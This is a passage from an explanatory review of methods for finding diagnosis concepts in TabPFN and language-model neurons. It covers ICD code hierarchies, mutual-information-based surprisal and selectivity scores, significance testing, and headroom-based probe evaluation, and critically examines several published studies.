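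Moving up the hierarchy removes the confusion between type 1 and type 2 diabetes, because their codes, E10 and E11, both belong to E. It doesn't help with visits that have no diabetes code.

Such omissions can make a neuron look less accurate than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have diabetes and coders record it for 120 of them. A neuron that was active for exactly those 200 patients would seem to be wrong about 80. A researcher could allow for random omissions, but coders are more likely to record diabetes when it affects the treatment or the bill, and very ill patients probably collect more codes of every kind. A neuron that represents severity of illness could therefore match the codes for diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure without representing any of these diseases.

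Coders may also record too many diagnoses, either by copying one from an earlier stay into a later one or by including one for billing. Copied codes are a particular problem for the TabPFN studies, whose 64 columns include long-standing conditions such as dementia and hypothyroidism. If a coder copies "dementia" from an old file and the table also has a dementia column, a neuron can match the label just by reproducing that column.

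### One code per patient, in 17 chapters

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) discarded most of the codes because of these errors. They looked for disease concepts in 11 open language models as the models processed discharge summaries, the reports doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. They kept only each summary's primary ICD-9 code, which records the main diagnosis, and replaced it with one of 17 broad disease chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory diseases.

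They argue that removing secondary codes should make the labels cleaner, because these codes are the most likely to come from an old file or from billing. They also argue that ICD is so detailed that a model's activations may not plausibly distinguish all its codes. Broad ICD chapters each have enough examples and a recognisable meaning, since they resemble the specialties of hospital departments. The final set had 8,617 summaries, with at most 1,000 per chapter. They used half to find the concepts and the other half to test them, with no patient in both halves.

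The chapters were easy to find. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into learned features and took the best single feature for each chapter. In the Qwen models, these features reached an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen summary from the chapter gets a higher value than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. A probe that used all the activations of a layer reached 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models.

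They also checked whether the features were specific. For each chapter, they took the ten best features, all of which were active on full summaries from that chapter. On summaries from the neighbouring chapter, an average of fewer than one of the ten was active. This suggests that the features do not respond to just any medical text.

These results show that 17 clean, broad labels can work, but not that finer labels would have failed, since the good scores are all for chapters. A test on BioBERT, an older language model trained on biomedical papers, gives some support to the argument about detail. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, tested whether BioBERT placed the description of a code closer to its true parent than to unrelated codes. It did so 85.1% of the time at the coarsest level of the hierarchy but only 58.6% at the finest, and it did worse on rare codes than on common ones.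 It is hard to know how far this applies to newer and much larger models, or to a model like TabPFN that takes no text as input. A model might also group diseases differently from ICD.

Keeping only the primary code removes doubtful positive labels but makes the negative ones much less reliable. The man of 58 has the heart attack as his main diagnosis and cardiogenic shock as his second, so he would no longer count as a patient in shock. The woman of 71 would no longer be labeled as having high blood pressure. Every patient gets exactly one chapter and a 0 for the other 16, so some of the zeros are false for people with several diseases.

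Billing rules also affect the order of the codes. MIMIC's *diagnoses icd*, which documents the hospital diagnoses, explains that these rules require sepsis to come second, after the infectious agent, so a search that used only primary codes could miss almost all sepsis cases. If the codes are grouped into 17 chapters, shock has no label of its own even when it is the main diagnosis, because ICD-9 puts it under symptoms and ill-defined conditions, along with fever and dizziness.

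The approach of Vaidyanathan and colleagues is reasonable for organ systems in long hospital stays, but it is poorly suited to finding a shock neuron. Emergency visits also have far fewer codes, so there are fewer irrelevant ones to remove.

### Other groupings

Researchers can group codes by clinical meaning instead of by their first characters. The Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, does this for both versions of ICD. Li, Li and Song (2026), in *HCOE*, use it to build a path of five levels for each diagnosis. Type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, code E11.2, has the path

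3 → 3.3 → 50 → E11 → E11.2

which runs from endocrine disease through diabetes with complications, at two levels, to type 2 diabetes and finally the code itself. The path offers levels between the letter E and the category E11 that the neuron studies lack. CCS also has a separate group for shock, so a researcher could label it without relying on where ICD happens to file it.

Phecodes are another way to group ICD codes. Geneticists developed them to define diseases for studies that compare many diagnoses with people's genes. Li, Li and Song tested how well the structure of CCS carries over to phecodes. They trained a model to place codes near their relatives in the CCS hierarchy, then used it to predict which codes shared a phecode. Its F-score, which combines the share of its matches that were right with the share of true matches it found, was 80.6%. BioBERT reached 69.9% without any training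 on CCS. The two groupings have much in common, but the test compares codes rather than patients, so it does not measure how many people would have a different label under each system.

SNOMED CT is a much larger clinical terminology, with several hundred thousand concepts. A condition can have more than one parent in it, so bacterial pneumonia can count as both an infection and a lung disease, while ICD lists it in only one place. Having multiple parents would suit a neuron that tracks infections anywhere in the body. But the MIMIC diagnosis tables contain ICD codes, and converting them to SNOMED CT would introduce errors without recovering any diagnosis that the coder left out.

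No study has yet scored TabPFN's neurons against all these groupings on the same patients. This would take little extra compute, since the activations stay the same and only the labels change. If a neuron matched "shock" under CCS but not under R57, the mismatch with R57 would probably be due to the ICD category.

### Giving a model the hierarchy

The hierarchy can also be built into a model instead of supplying labels for checking one. Most health-record sequence models treat related codes such as R570 and R579 as unrelated tokens. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (Thukral, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether including the relationship between codes helps these models.

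They built two versions after converting all ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-IV to ICD-10. One adds the first one, two and three characters of each code, so the thigh fracture S72.001A also counts as S, S7 and S72. The other uses a graph to link codes that often occur in the same visit, and to link each code to its official chapter, its official block and the group of codes with the same first two characters. For the same fracture, these are the chapter on injuries, the block S70–S79 and the group S7.

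Each model had three hierarchy levels that the researchers could switch on or off, giving seven combinations with at least one level on. They tested every combination on two tasks, predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days and whether a patient would have an emergency admission. The hierarchy significantly improved the result in 26 of the 28 comparisons with a model that lacked it. The comparisons share only four baselines, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern is consistent.

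No single level was best in every case. The model that used the characters of the code gained most from the three-character category, whereas the graph model used all levels. Thukral and colleagues also tested the models on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions from over 200 American hospitals. The graph's benefit carried over reliably to these other hospitals, more so than that of the added characters.

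The results are a good reason to keep several levels in a concept set, because the most useful level is hard to predict. They are much weaker evidence about what a neuron in TabPFN might represent, because the models tested received the codes themselves as input.

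## Scoring single neurons against concept labels

Once every patient has a list of concept labels, researchers can compare each neuron with each label. In Knauer and Rodner's study of the 12-layer TabPFN, 2,304 neurons and 24 letters make 55,296 pairs. Adding the categories and full codes brings the total to about 16 million. That is too many to inspect by hand, so researchers need a score to pick out the few pairs worth examining.

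To resemble a grandmother cell, a neuron has to be informative about one concept and uninformative about all the others. Knauer and Rodner measure the first property with a score called surprisal and the second with selectivity. Both scores are based on mutual information.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a neuron's activation a and a concept label b, it is

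I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a)

H(b) is the entropy of the label, or our uncertainty about it before seeing the neuron. H(b | a) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a share p of the patients has the concept, then H(b) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are in shock, so the entropy of the shock label is 0.325. A neuron has a high activation for 200 patients, 80 of whom are in shock, and a low activation for the other 800, 20 of whom are in shock. Knowing whether the activation is high or low reduces the entropy to 0.228, so the mutual information is 0.097, or about 30% of the original entropy. If only 20 of the 200 patients with high activations were in shock, the rate would be 10% in both groups and the mutual information would be zero.

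Mutual information can detect a relationship between a neuron and a concept even when activations do not rise or fall steadily with the concept. A neuron that took very high or very low values for patients in shock, and middling values for everyone else, would score well even though its correlation with the shock label could be zero.

Raw mutual information values are hard to compare between concepts. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have a rare disease, the entropy of that label is 0.056. A neuron that identified all ten without error would therefore have less mutual information with the disease than the mediocre neuron above has with shock.

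### Surprisal is a rank

Knauer and Rodner avoid this problem by comparing neurons only within a concept. For each concept, they sort all the neurons by mutual information and turn a neuron's position into a surprisal,

surprisal = −ln(r / N)

where r is the neuron's rank and N is the number of neurons. With 2,304 neurons, the best one for a concept gets 7.74, the second gets 7.05, the hundredth gets 3.14 and the last gets 0.

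One of the best results pairs neuron 113 in layer 12, the last layer, with the letter Q, which covers congenital malformations and chromosomal abnormalities in ICD-10. The neuron's surprisal for Q is 6.13. This implies a rank of 5 (2,304 × e^(−6.13) ≈ 5), so four neurons carried more information about Q.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ranked neurons in language models this way in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They sorted neurons by how much their average activation differed between concepts and gave the top 100 the highest saliency score, 1.0.

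Because surprisal is based on rank, some neuron always gets the maximum score, however weak its association with the concept. If a researcher labeled patients by tossing a coin, one neuron would still have slightly more mutual information with the tosses than the others, and its surprisal would be 7.74. Every real concept also has a top-ranked neuron, so the 24 letters produce at least 24 pairs with the maximum score. Neuron 113's surprisal of 6.13 places it among the best five neurons for Q, but all five could still be nearly useless for predicting Q.

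### Selectivity, and what it implies about neuron 113

Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total score that belongs to one concept. For neuron i and concept j,

selectivity(i, j) = surprisal(i, j) / [ surprisal(i, 1) + … + surprisal(i, C) ]

where C is the number of concepts in the set. Neuron 113 has a selectivity of 0.73 for Q, which sounds like a neuron devoted mostly to congenital conditions.

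The 73% share can also be read less favorably, because it implies that the neuron scored well below chance on the other letters. If 6.13 is 73% of the total, the total is 8.40, which leaves 2.27 for the other 23 letters, or about 0.1 each. A neuron with random ranks would average about 1. A surprisal of 0.1 corresponds to a rank of about 2,090 out of 2,304. If the neuron had instead done moderately well on one other letter, say a rank of 240, it would have had to rank last on the remaining 22.

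So neuron 113 must be one of the least informative neurons in the network for nearly every letter except Q (congenital conditions). A true grandmother cell for Q would show this pattern, but so would a neuron that carries hardly any information about diagnoses. For common letters such as I (circulatory diseases), many neurons are informative, so an uninformative one ranks at the bottom. Q is probably much rarer among emergency patients. If no neuron has much information about Q, the order of the neurons will be mostly noise, and an uninformative one can rank near the top.

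If 200 neurons are uninformative in this way and the order for Q is random, the chance that at least one of them ranks in the top five is about 37%. With a second rare letter, the chance rises to about 60%. These figures depend on the guess of 200, but they show how both measures can give the wrong neuron a high score. The simplest way to rule this out would be to check the neuron's mutual information with Q itself, or how well it predicts Q in new patients.

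### Could the scores be due to chance?

Researchers test a score by comparing it with a null distribution, the spread of scores they would expect if the neurons and concepts were unrelated. Knauer and Rodner used theoretical null distributions, which take little computing but require strong assumptions.

For surprisal, the theory is short. An unrelated neuron is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of ranking fifth or better is 5/2,304, or about 0.2%. In general,

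P(surprisal ≥ s) ≈ e^(−s)

A p-value of 0.002 would be convincing if someone had named neuron 113 in advance, but the search covered all 2,304 neurons, and five of them always rank fifth or better. The usual Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of neurons. This gives 2,304 × 5/2,304 = 5, which is capped at 1 because it is a probability. Even the top neuron gets 2,304 × 1/2,304 = 1, so surprisal can never be significant by itself after this correction, whatever the network has learned.

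Selectivity has more room to be surprising. If a neuron's ranks on the different concepts are independent of each other, the chance that a given concept takes a share of at least t is approximately

P(selectivity ≥ t) ≈ (1 − t)^(C − 1)

Knauer and Rodner combine the evidence from selectivity and corrected surprisal into one p-value. Since the corrected surprisal contributes nothing, a significant combined result must come from selectivity.

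The formula is very sensitive to C, the number of concepts. For example, a hypothetical neuron–concept pair with a selectivity of 0.5 has a p-value of 0.007 with 24 concepts, after multiplying by the number of pairs to correct for the search. The corrected p-value rises to 0.09 with 20 concepts, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and reaches 1 with 16.

This matters because the p-values in Knauer and Rodner's paper seem to fit a set of about 16 to 20 concepts better than the 24 letters they list. They don't report a smaller set; this is an inference from the arithmetic. The rarest letters may have been missing among the patients they used for scoring, which would shrink the set. They may also have allowed for overlap between the labels. Patients with one letter often have certain others, so 24 letters contain fewer than 24 independent pieces of information. A different correction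 for the size of the search could have a similar effect. The original code would probably show which explanation is correct.

The assumption of independent ranks is a bigger concern than the count. Some neurons are informative about illness in general and rank high for many letters, while others rank low for nearly all of them. If a neuron of the second kind ranks high for one letter by chance, its selectivity can reach a level that would be almost impossible if its ranks were independent. The test may then correctly reject independence without showing that the neuron is related to Q.

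### Picking one pair from the front

A neuron can have high surprisal and low selectivity, or the reverse, so Knauer and Rodner use a Pareto front to handle the trade-off. A neuron-concept pair is on the front if no other pair is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

They then mark the front's "knee", the point where both scores are fairly high. In *ConceptTracer*, which uses the same approach, the knee is the pair with the largest sum after each measure has been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a front consists of neuron 113 and two invented pairs:

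| Pair | Surprisal | Selectivity | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pair A | 7.74 | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 |
| Neuron 113 and Q | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.66 + 0.88 = 1.54 |
| Invented pair B | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 + 1.00 = 1.00 |

Neuron 113 is well ahead here. The sum gives equal weight to the full range of each measure, a convention with no basis in how the network works. The ranges also depend on the most extreme pairs, so adding one unusual neuron can move the knee.

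### Four tasks, two significant results

Knauer and Rodner ran the search once for each of four prediction tasks on the Boston emergency data. Their version of TabPFN could only handle a limited number of context rows, so for the three rarer outcomes they kept only as many patients without the outcome as with it. For hospital admission, they took 5,000 admitted patients and 5,000 who were not admitted.

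| Target | Context rows | Rows with the outcome | Significant result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 512 | 256 | No |
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 2,712 | 1,356 | Yes |
| Either of these | 2,948 | 1,474 | No |
| Admission to hospital | 10,000 | 5,000 | Yes |

The knee was a pair that included V for three of the tasks, and the pair of neuron 113 and Q for the other. The paper's abstract describes the saliency and selectivity of such neurons as moderate.

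The two tasks in the middle of the table are nearly identical. Everyone who went to intensive care within 12 hours also counts as having "either of these", so the tasks share 1,356 of the 1,474 positive rows, or 92%. If the significant result for intensive care reflected something stable in how TabPFN processes these patients, we would expect a similar result in the combined task, but the result there is not significant. The two results may lie just on either side of the significance threshold, and the context rows without the outcome could also differ. Still, this pair of tasks is the closest the study comes to repeating an experiment.

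The number of context rows does not explain the pattern either, since the combined task had slightly more of them than the intensive-care task.

### What *ConceptTracer* changed

*ConceptTracer*, a follow-up by Knauer and Rodner with Andre Beinrucker, presents a dashboard of the same name where users can look up the scores for a whole network, a layer, a single neuron or a single concept. By default, the dashboard shows only significant scores.

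The most important change is that saliency no longer depends on rank. It is now the normalised mutual information between the neuron and the concept, which runs from 0 to 1:

saliency(i, j) = Î(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ holds the activations of neuron i for all patients, and bⱼ holds their labels for concept j. Mutual information can be normalised in several ways, and the paper does not give its formula. A common choice is to divide by the entropy of the label, which would give the shock neuron in the earlier example a score of 0.30. A neuron that matches a label poorly now gets a low score even if every other neuron matches it worse, so the coin-toss label would no longer have a high-scoring neuron. Selectivity is still a share of the neuron's total, but it now uses the new saliency instead of surprisal.

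Normalising by label entropy can inflate the scores of rare concepts. If only ten patients have a disease, the label's entropy is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies any chance association. The minimum of 100 cases per concept should limit this.

*ConceptTracer* also improved the test for chance. Instead of deriving a null distribution, it creates one by permutation, shuffling the patients' labels and recomputing all the scores. Each patient's labels move together, so the woman in shock might receive all the labels of the 34-year-old with chest pain, including R, R07 and R079, but she could never receive R07 without R. Shuffling each label separately would produce such impossible combinations and hide how much the concepts overlap.

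To correct for the size of the search, the researchers use a max-statistic. After each shuffle, they record only the highest score among all pairs. If an observed score exceeds this maximum in, say, 990 of 1,000 shuffles, its p-value is about 0.01. This suits a network whose neighbouring layers hold nearly the same embeddings, because near-copies of a neuron barely change the maximum, whereas a Bonferroni correction would count each one as a separate test.

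The shuffling assumes that any visit's labels could equally well have belonged to any other visit. But the test set contains 88,287 visits by 65,169 people, so some people appear several times, often with similar measurements and the same codes. Treating their visits as unrelated makes the data seem more informative than they are, so the p-values are probably somewhat too small. Shuffling the labels of whole patients instead of single visits would be more convincing, but harder because people have different numbers of visits.

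Each pair has one p-value for saliency and one for selectivity, which are combined with a Bonferroni correction. The usual form of this correction doubles the smaller p-value, so a pair could be significant because of its selectivity alone. Finding a neuron that passes both tests requires checking the two p-values separately, and the dashboard provides both.

### Fewer neurons, different concepts

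The model in *ConceptTracer* has 24 layers of 192 coordinates, or 4,608 neurons, which matches the description of the TabPFN-2.5 classifier in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The *ConceptTracer* model predicted the four outcomes reasonably well, with test-set AUCs between 0.79 and 0.85.

Fewer than 1% of the neurons (at most 46) were significantly salient and selective for a concept. This suggests that neurons resembling grandmother cells are uncommon in this model, if they exist at all. The other neurons may still be associated with a diagnosis, since the test compares each score with the best of a very large number of chance scores and modest associations will often fail it.

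The leading concepts also differed. For deaths in hospital, the pairs on the Pareto front involved C (malignant tumours), I (circulatory diseases), E66 (obesity) and E87 (fluid and electrolyte disorders). For the other three tasks, they involved F (mental disorders) and F32 (depressive episode), with I50 (heart failure) also appearing for hospital admission. Neither Q nor V appeared for any task.

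| | Knauer and Rodner | *ConceptTracer* |
|---|---|---|
| Layers × coordinates | 12 × 192 | 24 × 192 |
| Context rows, by task | 512 to 10,000 | 352 to 7,512 |
| Strength of association | Rank by mutual information | Normalised mutual information |
| Test for chance | Theoretical distribution | Shuffled labels |
| Concepts with few cases | Kept | Removed below 100 cases |
| Leading concepts | Q, V | F, F32, I, I50, C, E66, E87 |

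The change from ranks to normalised mutual information seems a more likely cause than the filter for rare concepts, because it removes the advantage of ranking first among weak neurons. All 24 letters passed the filter, so Q and V were presumably still available. The newer model could also have different neurons, and the new context rows could have changed their activations. All of this changed at once between the two studies, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Computing both scores on the same activations would separate the effect of the measure from that of the model, without a new fit.

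The agreement between the intensive-care task and the combined task is more encouraging. The two tasks gave conflicting results in the first study, but here both lead to F and F32. A reliable method should give similar answers for both targets because they share most of their positive cases.

### Two neurons in more detail

*ConceptTracer* describes two neurons in detail, one of which, neuron 162 in layer 0, matches E87. The model's input table has a single column for fluid and electrolyte disorders, which covers both E87 and E86 (volume depletion, or loss of body fluid). The neuron's saliency is 0.12 lower for E86 than for E87, and its selectivity is 0.03 lower. The researchers suggest that the network may be differentiating between two conditions that the column combines.

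These gaps also put a lower limit on the neuron's scores. Its saliency for E87 must be at least 0.12, and its selectivity at least 0.03. A neuron that scored equally on all 282 categories would have a selectivity of 0.0035, so this one is at least eight times as selective for E87. That is much more informative than a rank. But layer 0 is at the start of the network, and the column already contains part of the answer.

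Neuron 145 in layer 22 matches the letter I. Among patients with a code under I, the columns for irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure are among the four with the most mutual information with the neuron's activation. The researchers suggest that this is integration, meaning that the neuron combines several related columns. That may be so, but a neuron that mainly tracked age would show something similar, because both conditions become more common with age. A simple test would be to check whether the association holds among patients of roughly the same age.

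The pairs on the front come from early, middle and late layers, so *ConceptTracer* suggests that TabPFN may not favour particular layers for concepts. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern for the prediction target. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, they trained linear probes to read the target class from each layer of TabPFN v2. The probes' average accuracy over 49 datasets stayed near chance through most of the network, then jumped from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9.

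The two findings are compatible. A model can predict the target of a new row only by comparing it with the context rows, which may take many layers. A diagnosis such as heart failure may be partly visible in the row itself, so a neuron could carry information about it from the first layer. The front also contains only a handful of pairs per task, too few to support strong conclusions about 24 layers.

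### The size of the concept set

Selectivity depends heavily on the number of concepts in the set, as *ConceptTracer* acknowledges. A neuron equally associated with every concept has a selectivity of 1/24 (4.2%) among the letters and 1/354 (0.28%) among the full codes. The significant pairs therefore form two separate clusters, with the letters at high selectivity and the categories and full codes at low selectivity.

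A neuron with a clear favourite is affected too. Suppose its saliency is 0.30 for shock and 0.01 for every other concept.

| Concepts in the set | Calculation | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 23 × 0.01) | 0.57 |
| 354 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 353 × 0.01) | 0.08 |

The same neuron looks specialized in the first set, but in the second, 92% of its total mutual information appears to be with other concepts. The 0.01 may be estimation error, since estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to come out slightly above zero for unrelated variables. Hundreds of these small errors then add up to a large total.

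Dividing by the even share only partly fixes this. The neuron has 14 times the even share among 24 concepts and 28 times among 354, so it looks twice as selective in the larger set. Comparing its best concept with the runner-up would be more stable, because adding irrelevant concepts would leave the ratio at 30 to 1. The drawback is that the runner-up may be almost the same concept, as with cardiogenic shock and unspecified shock.

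The number of concepts at each level also affects which neuron-concept pairs rank highest. A neuron that ranked first for one of the 5,684 full codes in the original study and had ordinary ranks for the rest would have a selectivity of about 7.74 / (7.74 + 5,683), or 0.1%. With 24 letters, its selectivity would be about 25%. Letters therefore have a large advantage when a search puts all levels on one Pareto front. All four of Knauer and Rodner's best pairs involved letters, but this advantage would produce that result even if TabPFN represented narrower diagnoses just as well. It would be fairer to compare concepts only within the same level.

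A neuron's selectivity score depends on which concepts are in the comparison set, as well as how many. For example, removing sepsis and major bleeding would make a "severity" neuron look more selective for shock, because its associations with those two concepts would no longer count. The score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the concepts compared.

### Comparing the search with sparse probes

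Both studies compare their search with two methods based on sparse probing, which predicts a concept from as few neurons as possible, sometimes only one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probes to test for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models. It found that early layers often spread a property over several neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader features of the context.

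The baseline called optimal probing fits a separate logistic regression for every neuron and concept,

P(b = 1 | a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wa + c)))

where a is the neuron's activation and w and c are fitted numbers. For each concept, it keeps the neuron whose regression gives the observed labels the highest probability.

The other baseline fits one regression per concept using all the neurons together, then picks the neuron with the largest mean absolute SHAP value. SHAP values divide each prediction among the inputs. In a linear model, a neuron's SHAP value for a patient is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation for that patient and its average activation. This method is risky in TabPFN because, if several layers hold near-copies of a useful neuron, the regression can split the weight among them, and each may then have only small SHAP values.

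Each baseline returns one neuron per concept. Knauer and Rodner report that their search dominated both baselines on surprisal and selectivity. *ConceptTracer* reports that the baselines recovered only part of its Pareto front and missed the most selective pairs. It suggests that finding the best pairs requires an exhaustive search.

The first result was guaranteed because the search scores every neuron-concept pair, including all the pairs that the baselines choose. Its front is therefore at least as good as theirs on the search's two measures, for any network and any data, even random numbers. The comparison can show how much the baselines miss, but not whether the search is better at finding meaningful neurons.

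The baselines were also designed for a different goal, which is to find the neuron that best predicts a concept. They don't penalize a neuron for predicting many other concepts too, so we would expect them to miss the most selective pairs. Optimal probing is also exhaustive, since it fits a regression for every neuron and concept, so the difference in results comes from how each method scores neurons and how many it keeps.

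A more useful comparison would judge all three methods by a measure that none of them optimises. Researchers could pick neurons using one group of patients, then test on another group how well each neuron separates patients with the concept from patients with similar conditions. For a shock neuron, that could mean separating patients in shock from patients who have sepsis but not low blood pressure. The search might still score highest, but the choice of measure would no longer guarantee it.

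## Telling a meaningful score from an empty one

A significant score means only that a neuron and a concept are unlikely to be completely unrelated. With enough patients, even a very weak relationship can be significant. *ConceptTracer*'s test set has about 88,000 visits, and its search covers roughly 3 million pairs of neurons and concepts. With that many visits, a correlation of 0.02 would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all the pairs, although the neuron would account for only 0.04% of the variation in the diagnosis.

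Strong associations can be empty too, as with a neuron that just copies the blood-pressure column. A published probe of a language model seems to have had a similar problem. The probe predicted a user's age group from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 98% accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg re-examined it and found that a simple classifier given only the words of the conversation also reached 98%. Language models had written these conversations while playing users of a given age, so the wording revealed the age group. We therefore can't tell from the probe's score whether the model represents the user's age.

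### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is how well a few simple inputs predict the concept, and the ceiling is how well the full input predicts it. The gap between them is the headroom. All three scores use R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. For a target T and simple inputs O, the floor is

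R²_floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

where Var(T | O) is the variation in T that remains once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input I in place of O. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is then

U = (R²_probe − R²_floor) / (R²_ceiling − R²_floor)

A probe at the floor gets 0, and a probe that extracts everything the input reveals gets 1.

Garg tested the method on small networks trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect into one estimate. Each study i reports an effect xᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for its random error. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that the network never receives. To weight the studies properly, the network needs to estimate τ², which enters the studies' total precision:

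S = Σ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

The probe's target was log S. The simple inputs were the reported variances σᵢ². The full input also included the effects xᵢ, whose spread helps in estimating τ².

After training, Garg switched the networks to data in which random error was a much larger part of the differences between studies. The results for the largest network were:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
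| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On the original data the share is (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78, and on the shifted data it is (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82. The probe recovered about four fifths of what was available in both cases. Its raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the shifted studies contain less information about τ², not because the network's representation became much worse.

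Headroom shrinks when the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or when the input hardly reveals that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Here, most of the shrinkage came from the lower ceiling. Conditional probing, an older method, uses no ceiling and would have been misleading. It measures how much the activations add to the simple inputs, and this gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

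The network's prediction error rose twelvefold while the share stayed stable, so a stable share does not mean that the network worked as well as before. Its error went from within 3% of that of an ideal estimator given τ² to about twice that estimator's error. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the network has to estimate τ², but the network may also have used the available information less well.

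### scGPT and a fine-tuned TabPFN

Garg also applied the method to scGPT, a foundation model for gene activity in single cells. The target was again a precision, this time for measurements of a gene. This precision depends on sequencing depth (roughly how many molecules the machine reads) and on how much the gene's activity really varies between cells. Garg used depth alone to set the floor. To prevent the ceiling from recomputing the target, Garg estimated the real variation from half the cells and used the other half as input.

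An appendix reports a similar test of TabPFN-3 on molecules. Garg fine-tuned the model to predict the difference between HOMO and LUMO, two energy levels of a molecule's electrons, and then probed it for each level separately. The floor came from summaries such as the molecule's composition, charge and overall shape, to which the full input added detailed geometry.

| Model and target | Probe | Floor | Ceiling | Share |
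|---|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT, 10k human cells | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| scGPT, 20k cells from several donors | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| scGPT, breast tumour | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| scGPT, lung tumour | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| TabPFN-3, HOMO | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| TabPFN-3, LUMO | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The probe with the highest raw score, 0.81, recovered only 57% of its headroom, while the LUMO probe recovered 82% with a raw score of 0.66. For TabPFN-3, the simple summaries already accounted for most of each raw score. The shares barely changed when Garg tried four sets of summaries, from composition and charge alone to the full list. For HOMO, they ranged from 0.69 to 0.71.

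These results are encouraging for TabPFN, but they come from whole layers compressed to 64 numbers, not from single neurons. The model had also been fine-tuned on real molecules, so the results may not apply to TabPFN as most people use it.

### A diagnosis probe on triage data

Suppose a researcher fits TabPFN to the Boston emergency data to predict transfer to intensive care, and finds a neuron associated with the code R57 (shock). The vital signs in this database date from the patient's arrival and the diagnosis codes from discharge, so the highest score the neuron could reach for this code should be well below 1. *Clinical decision support using pseudo-notes from multiple streams of EHR data* describes when each type of data was recorded.

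The researcher first has to choose the full input. All new patients in one fit share the same context rows, so those rows can't distinguish one patient from another. The ceiling is therefore how well the patient's 64 columns predict shock. To estimate it, the researcher could train boosted trees to predict R57 from those columns, or fit TabPFN separately for R57.

Systolic blood pressure and heart rate are a natural choice for the simple inputs because a doctor would check them first. The baseline model should be flexible enough to learn combinations such as their ratio. A purely linear model could set the baseline score too low and make the neuron look better than it is.

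A score is also needed. Garg uses accuracy for yes-or-no labels, but accuracy works badly for a rare diagnosis. If 2% of patients have R57, anyone can be 98% accurate by never predicting shock. It is better to predict a probability for each patient and compute

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the prevalence, here 0.02. This fits Garg's definitions, since p(1 − p) is the variance of the label.

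Suppose the ceiling is 0.30, the neuron scores 0.15 and a probe of its whole layer scores 0.27. With blood pressure and heart rate as the simple inputs, the floor is 0.12. The neuron then recovers (0.15 − 0.12) / (0.30 − 0.12) = 0.17 of the headroom, and the layer recovers 0.83. Other choices of simple inputs give other answers:

| Simple inputs | Floor | Neuron's share | Layer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
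| Systolic pressure | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Pressure and heart rate | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Pressure, heart rate and the triage nurse's severity rating | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.70 |

The layer has a good deal of information about shock under all three choices. The neuron looks useful compared with blood pressure alone, but it predicts shock less well than the two vital signs and the nurse's rating together. A researcher could easily pick the row of the table that suits their conclusion, so Garg recommends choosing the inputs before looking at the probe scores and reporting several nested sets when no single one is obviously right.

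Errors in the ceiling also distort the shares. If the researcher's trees were poor and reached only 0.24, the layer's share in the middle row would be 1.25. A share well above 1 is a sign that the estimated ceiling is too low. The neuron's share would rise from 0.17 to 0.25, which looks normal, so nobody would notice the error from the neuron alone.

### Random labels

A flexible probe may learn a task with little help from the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by training probes on random labels. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could only do well by memorising each word's tag.

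A small neural network used to probe ELMo was 97.3% accurate on real parts of speech and 92.8% accurate on randomly assigned ones. A linear probe was 97.2% and 71.2% accurate. The two probes did almost equally well on real parts of speech, but the linear probe's score is much better evidence about ELMo because that probe was worse at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies selectivity. The neuron studies cite them for the term but define it differently.

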